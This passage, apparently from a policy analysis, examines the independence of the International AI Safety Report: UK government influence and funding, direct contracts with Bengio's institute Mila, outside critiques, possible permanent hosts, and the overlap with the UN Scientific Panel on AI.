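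UK officials have more access to the drafting than officials from other governments do. According to the UK government, DSIT's chief scientific adviser held the UK's seat on the panel in July 2025. The department could therefore comment on a draft and have its own institute process the comment. This gives officials more chances to suggest text, though they cannot insert it themselves. Outsiders cannot check how often officials made suggestions or Bengio turned them down.

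The 2026 edition came out without US backing, which is the best evidence against a government veto. It is weaker evidence about the UK, because the US neither pays for the Report nor hosts its secretariat. A passage that Bengio kept despite UK opposition would be better evidence, but no such case is public. Panel members' right to print a dissent protects them if they disagree with the Chair, but it does not make the Chair independent of the funder.

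The Open Government Licence on the 2026 edition limits the effect of Crown ownership by letting anyone copy, adapt and republish the text if they credit the source. Ministers could take a published edition off a government website, but they could not stop other people from circulating it. The licence offers no protection before publication.

There is therefore much stronger evidence that the Report's wording is independent of the UK than that the project as a whole is. Bengio appears to control the content, but the UK decides whether he has the staff, money and position to produce another Report.

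### The contracts with the Chair's institute

DSIT awarded both writing contracts to Mila, Bengio's institute, and defended the second by the direct link it would create between him and the writers. This is a reasonable way to keep authors off the government's payroll, but it is uncomfortable as procurement because the same link also creates a possible conflict of interest. Bengio selects the writers, Mila receives the money to hire them, and no other organisation had a chance to bid.

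In the April 2025 notice, DSIT officials answered "Yes" to whether they had prepared or revised a conflicts-of-interest assessment. DSIT is not known to have published the assessment, so it is unclear whether officials found a conflict, what they did about it, or whether Bengio had any say in the choice of Mila. There is no evidence that he gained personally from either contract.

By February 2026 Bengio was only an adviser to Mila, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. This probably reduced his interest in Mila's income, but it weakened DSIT's case for the direct award.

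Bengio's position at LawZero may now be the more important interest. LawZero works on safer AI, while the Report assesses how serious the risks are and how well existing safeguards work. A sceptical reader could worry that the head of a safety organisation benefits when a report finds large risks. Bengio has not hidden the affiliation, which is on the contributors' page. However, the UK government's 2024 rules called for transparency about contributors' interests, and the contents list of the 2026 edition has no section for declarations, which would tell readers more than a list of affiliations.

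Bengio tries to keep his roles separate in public. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview from the day of the 2026 launch, he argued as a researcher, not as Chair, that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI.

### What outside analysts have said

The most detailed published assessment came out in August 2024, after the interim report. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, drew on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford. They called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and then criticised it on four grounds:

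- It covered only advanced, general-purpose AI, and so left out systems such as facial recognition that already affect many people.
- It covered only risks, although many countries care at least as much about benefits.
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK had set the procedures unilaterally.
- It used only published sources, with no way to take in classified or company data or to hear from the public.

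Pouget and colleagues considered such limits inevitable in a new and urgent project. They were concerned that the UK's role could weaken the report's legitimacy, since governments have less reason to accept the findings of a process they had no part in designing. They did not accuse the UK of interfering with the text. They thought highly of AISI's work and wrote that the UN would find it difficult to replicate such a knowledgeable secretariat.

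These analysts had some ties to the project. Two of the 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, also helped write the 2026 edition, and the Carnegie Endowment reviewed its drafts. They were still willing to criticise the project, but the field is small and many of the people in it know each other.

Bengio has since answered some of the criticisms. Companies and civil society groups have reviewed drafts since the first full report, although there is still no formal channel for confidential data. In response to criticism of the focus on risk, the 2026 edition states that people will only get the full benefits of AI if its risks are managed well.

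Participation has changed less. Of the 33 writers, only Ng, who works at Concordia AI in Beijing, has a listed organisation clearly outside Europe and North America. The writers' affiliations don't show their nationalities, and the senior advisers are somewhat more varied, with members at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. But a government in Africa or South Asia could fairly object that researchers from its region comment on the Report but don't write it.

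Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a stricter standard for choosing authors in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's main expert committee would have no direct ties to industry or government, and would exclude current government employees and anyone earning significant consulting income from a government. They did not apply this test to the Report. If they had, Nicole Wheeler, who works at the government-sponsored Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), would probably have failed it. Whether the other writers would have passed depends on how much they earned and whether DSIT money paid through Mila counts as government income.

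Morse and colleagues were less concerned about institutions. They suggested that AISI serve as vice-chair of a UN working group on AI capabilities and risks because it had experience organising the Report. They thought this would also make it easier to combine the two reports, if desired.

### Candidates for a permanent host

The UK promised in January 2025 to run the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term home. Pouget and colleagues had already rated three candidates on competence, independence from governments and companies, robustness (whether political disputes would disrupt their work) and global inclusiveness.

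| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had technical staff and good access to companies, but they belonged to a small group of friendly countries that did not include China. The OECD had long produced expert reports every year, but was seen as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, had fewer geopolitical associations but often raised money project by project. Pouget and colleagues accepted that the UK might have to carry on until one of them was ready.

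They did not rate the UK. On their criteria, it would probably score well for competence and badly for inclusiveness. Its robustness looked better in 2024 than after the government decided to break up DSIT.

Moving the Report to the network of institutes has also become a less convincing way to reduce the UK's role, because AISI could remain central to the Report. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT on 19 March 2026, said that AISI coordinates the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

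From the beginning of the search, UK officials were in the awkward position of planning the future of their own project, because the 2024 rules gave the secretariat the job of exploring options for producing reports after 2024.

### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created another possible host for the report in August 2025, when it set up the UN Scientific Panel. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Their terms run until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. On 3 March the members elected Bengio as co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

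Bengio now leads two international reviews of AI research, with very different arrangements behind them:

| | The Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose Bengio | UK ministers | The panel's 40 members |
| Who chose the experts | Bengio | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Length of term | Bengio's was extended by 12 months in 2025 | Three years for members |
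| Known funders | UK government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Secretariat | AISI, with a team at Mila | UN technology office, with staff from two UN agencies |
| Government approval of the text | Not required | Not required |
| Scope | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

The UN Scientific Panel depends less on any single government, but its finances are not secure. The General Assembly asked Guterres to support it "within existing resources". When a journalist at the launch pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, Guterres replied that he had no doubt there would be ways to fund the panel (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

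Donors later helped fund the UN panel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised it for naming its funders without giving amounts or conditions. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, but the panel had not published their declarations. Tucker and colleagues also wanted a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate. Most of this applies to the Report too, although the UK has published the values of its contracts with Mila, if not the full cost. The Report has only one known funder, and its secretariat also works inside a body with its own agenda.

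Some of the panel's members also have outside ties. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the 40 have their main jobs at large US technology companies. Yutaka Matsuo, from Japan, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Japanese Cabinet Office, according to his United Nations biography, and Japan is one of the donors. There is no evidence that these ties affected the panel's work.

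Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that governments disagreed over how independent the panel should be. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, while the Global North fiercely opposed any government influence. It would be hard for the Report to meet the Global North's standard, since its secretariat works for a government.

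The United States rejected the panel. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", Euronews (2026) reported ten days after the Report's second edition came out. Moving the Report to the UN would therefore probably not win back American support.

### Two reports with similar designs

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, the environment and child safety, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Like the International AI Safety Report, it makes no policy recommendations. According to Mila, Bengio and Ressa wanted to avoid politicising the evidence. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

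The two projects share several people besides Bengio. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee on the Report's panel in July 2025, coordinates the secretariat of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Balaraman Ravindran, then India's nominee on the Report's panel, is a member of the UN panel, as is Bernhard Schölkopf, who was a senior adviser on the Report's 2026 edition.

Participants at a policy dialogue in July 2026 noticed that both reports dealt with job disruption, biosecurity and threats to individual autonomy (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

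Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different division of labour. They wanted the UN to produce a broad report every few years, negotiated with governments to win their support, while another body published a quick, independent one on advanced AI. The UN instead chose an annual report by experts, with no government approval of the findings. This design is close to the Report's, which makes it harder to explain why the world needs both.

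Bengio answers that the Report can concentrate on emerging risks while the UN panel covers more. But Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN's preliminary report also puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, which they say matches the research agendas of some prominent members. If they are right, subjects the Report dropped in 2026, such as bias, may get less attention from the UN than Bengio's plan assumes. The UN panel intends to publish separate briefs on the environment and child safety, which would fill some of the gap.

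A merger would give the Report a longer-term home and end its reliance on one government, but it could also slow the Report down and reduce its technical depth. Pouget and colleagues warned against putting both kinds of report under the UN for this reason, though they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable choice if there could be only one. No plan for a merger has been made public.

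### The Report and AISI since February 2026

At the Delhi summit on 20 February, Bengio said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting", according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). He did not announce a third edition or say that he would stay on as Chair. He also suggested that scientists could set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them. The UK's terms rule out recommendations but not options, though a list of options could still be awkward for the government paying for it.

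The second Mila contract was due to end on 31 March. As of 5 December 2026, there is no known announcement of a third edition, a new contract, a new Chair or another extension for Bengio. In the previous cycle, DSIT announced the next contract less than three months after the first full report, whereas ten months have now passed since the second. Work may still be continuing without an announcement, since DSIT signed its first contract with Mila three months after the interim report was published.

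Lloyd did not mention the Report in her March answer about AISI's international partnerships. On 23 June she told the Lords how the UK works with other countries on AI, and listed the summits, the G7, the UN and the network of institutes, but not the Report (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Short answers in Parliament don't cover every government project, but the Report does not seem to have been a priority for ministers.

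It is also unclear which part of government now hosts the secretariat. The government said in July that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan as AI minister at both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is consistent with the planned move but does not confirm it, because she did not mention AISI or the Report.

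Onwurah asked what specific assessment of conflicts of interest officials had made before they allowed ARIA's chair to take a role at the AI company Anthropic. No MP is known to have asked the same question about DSIT's contracts with Mila.

If AISI moves, the secretariat will presumably go with it. Its staff would then work closer to the prime minister, which could make the Report look less independent even if Bengio kept all his powers. The government has not said publicly which department would pay for another edition or take over DSIT's promise to keep the secretariat running. Onwurah's letter is the latest known evidence on who in government is responsible for AI. The latest known discussion of the Report is Tanner and colleagues' account of 11 August 2026.
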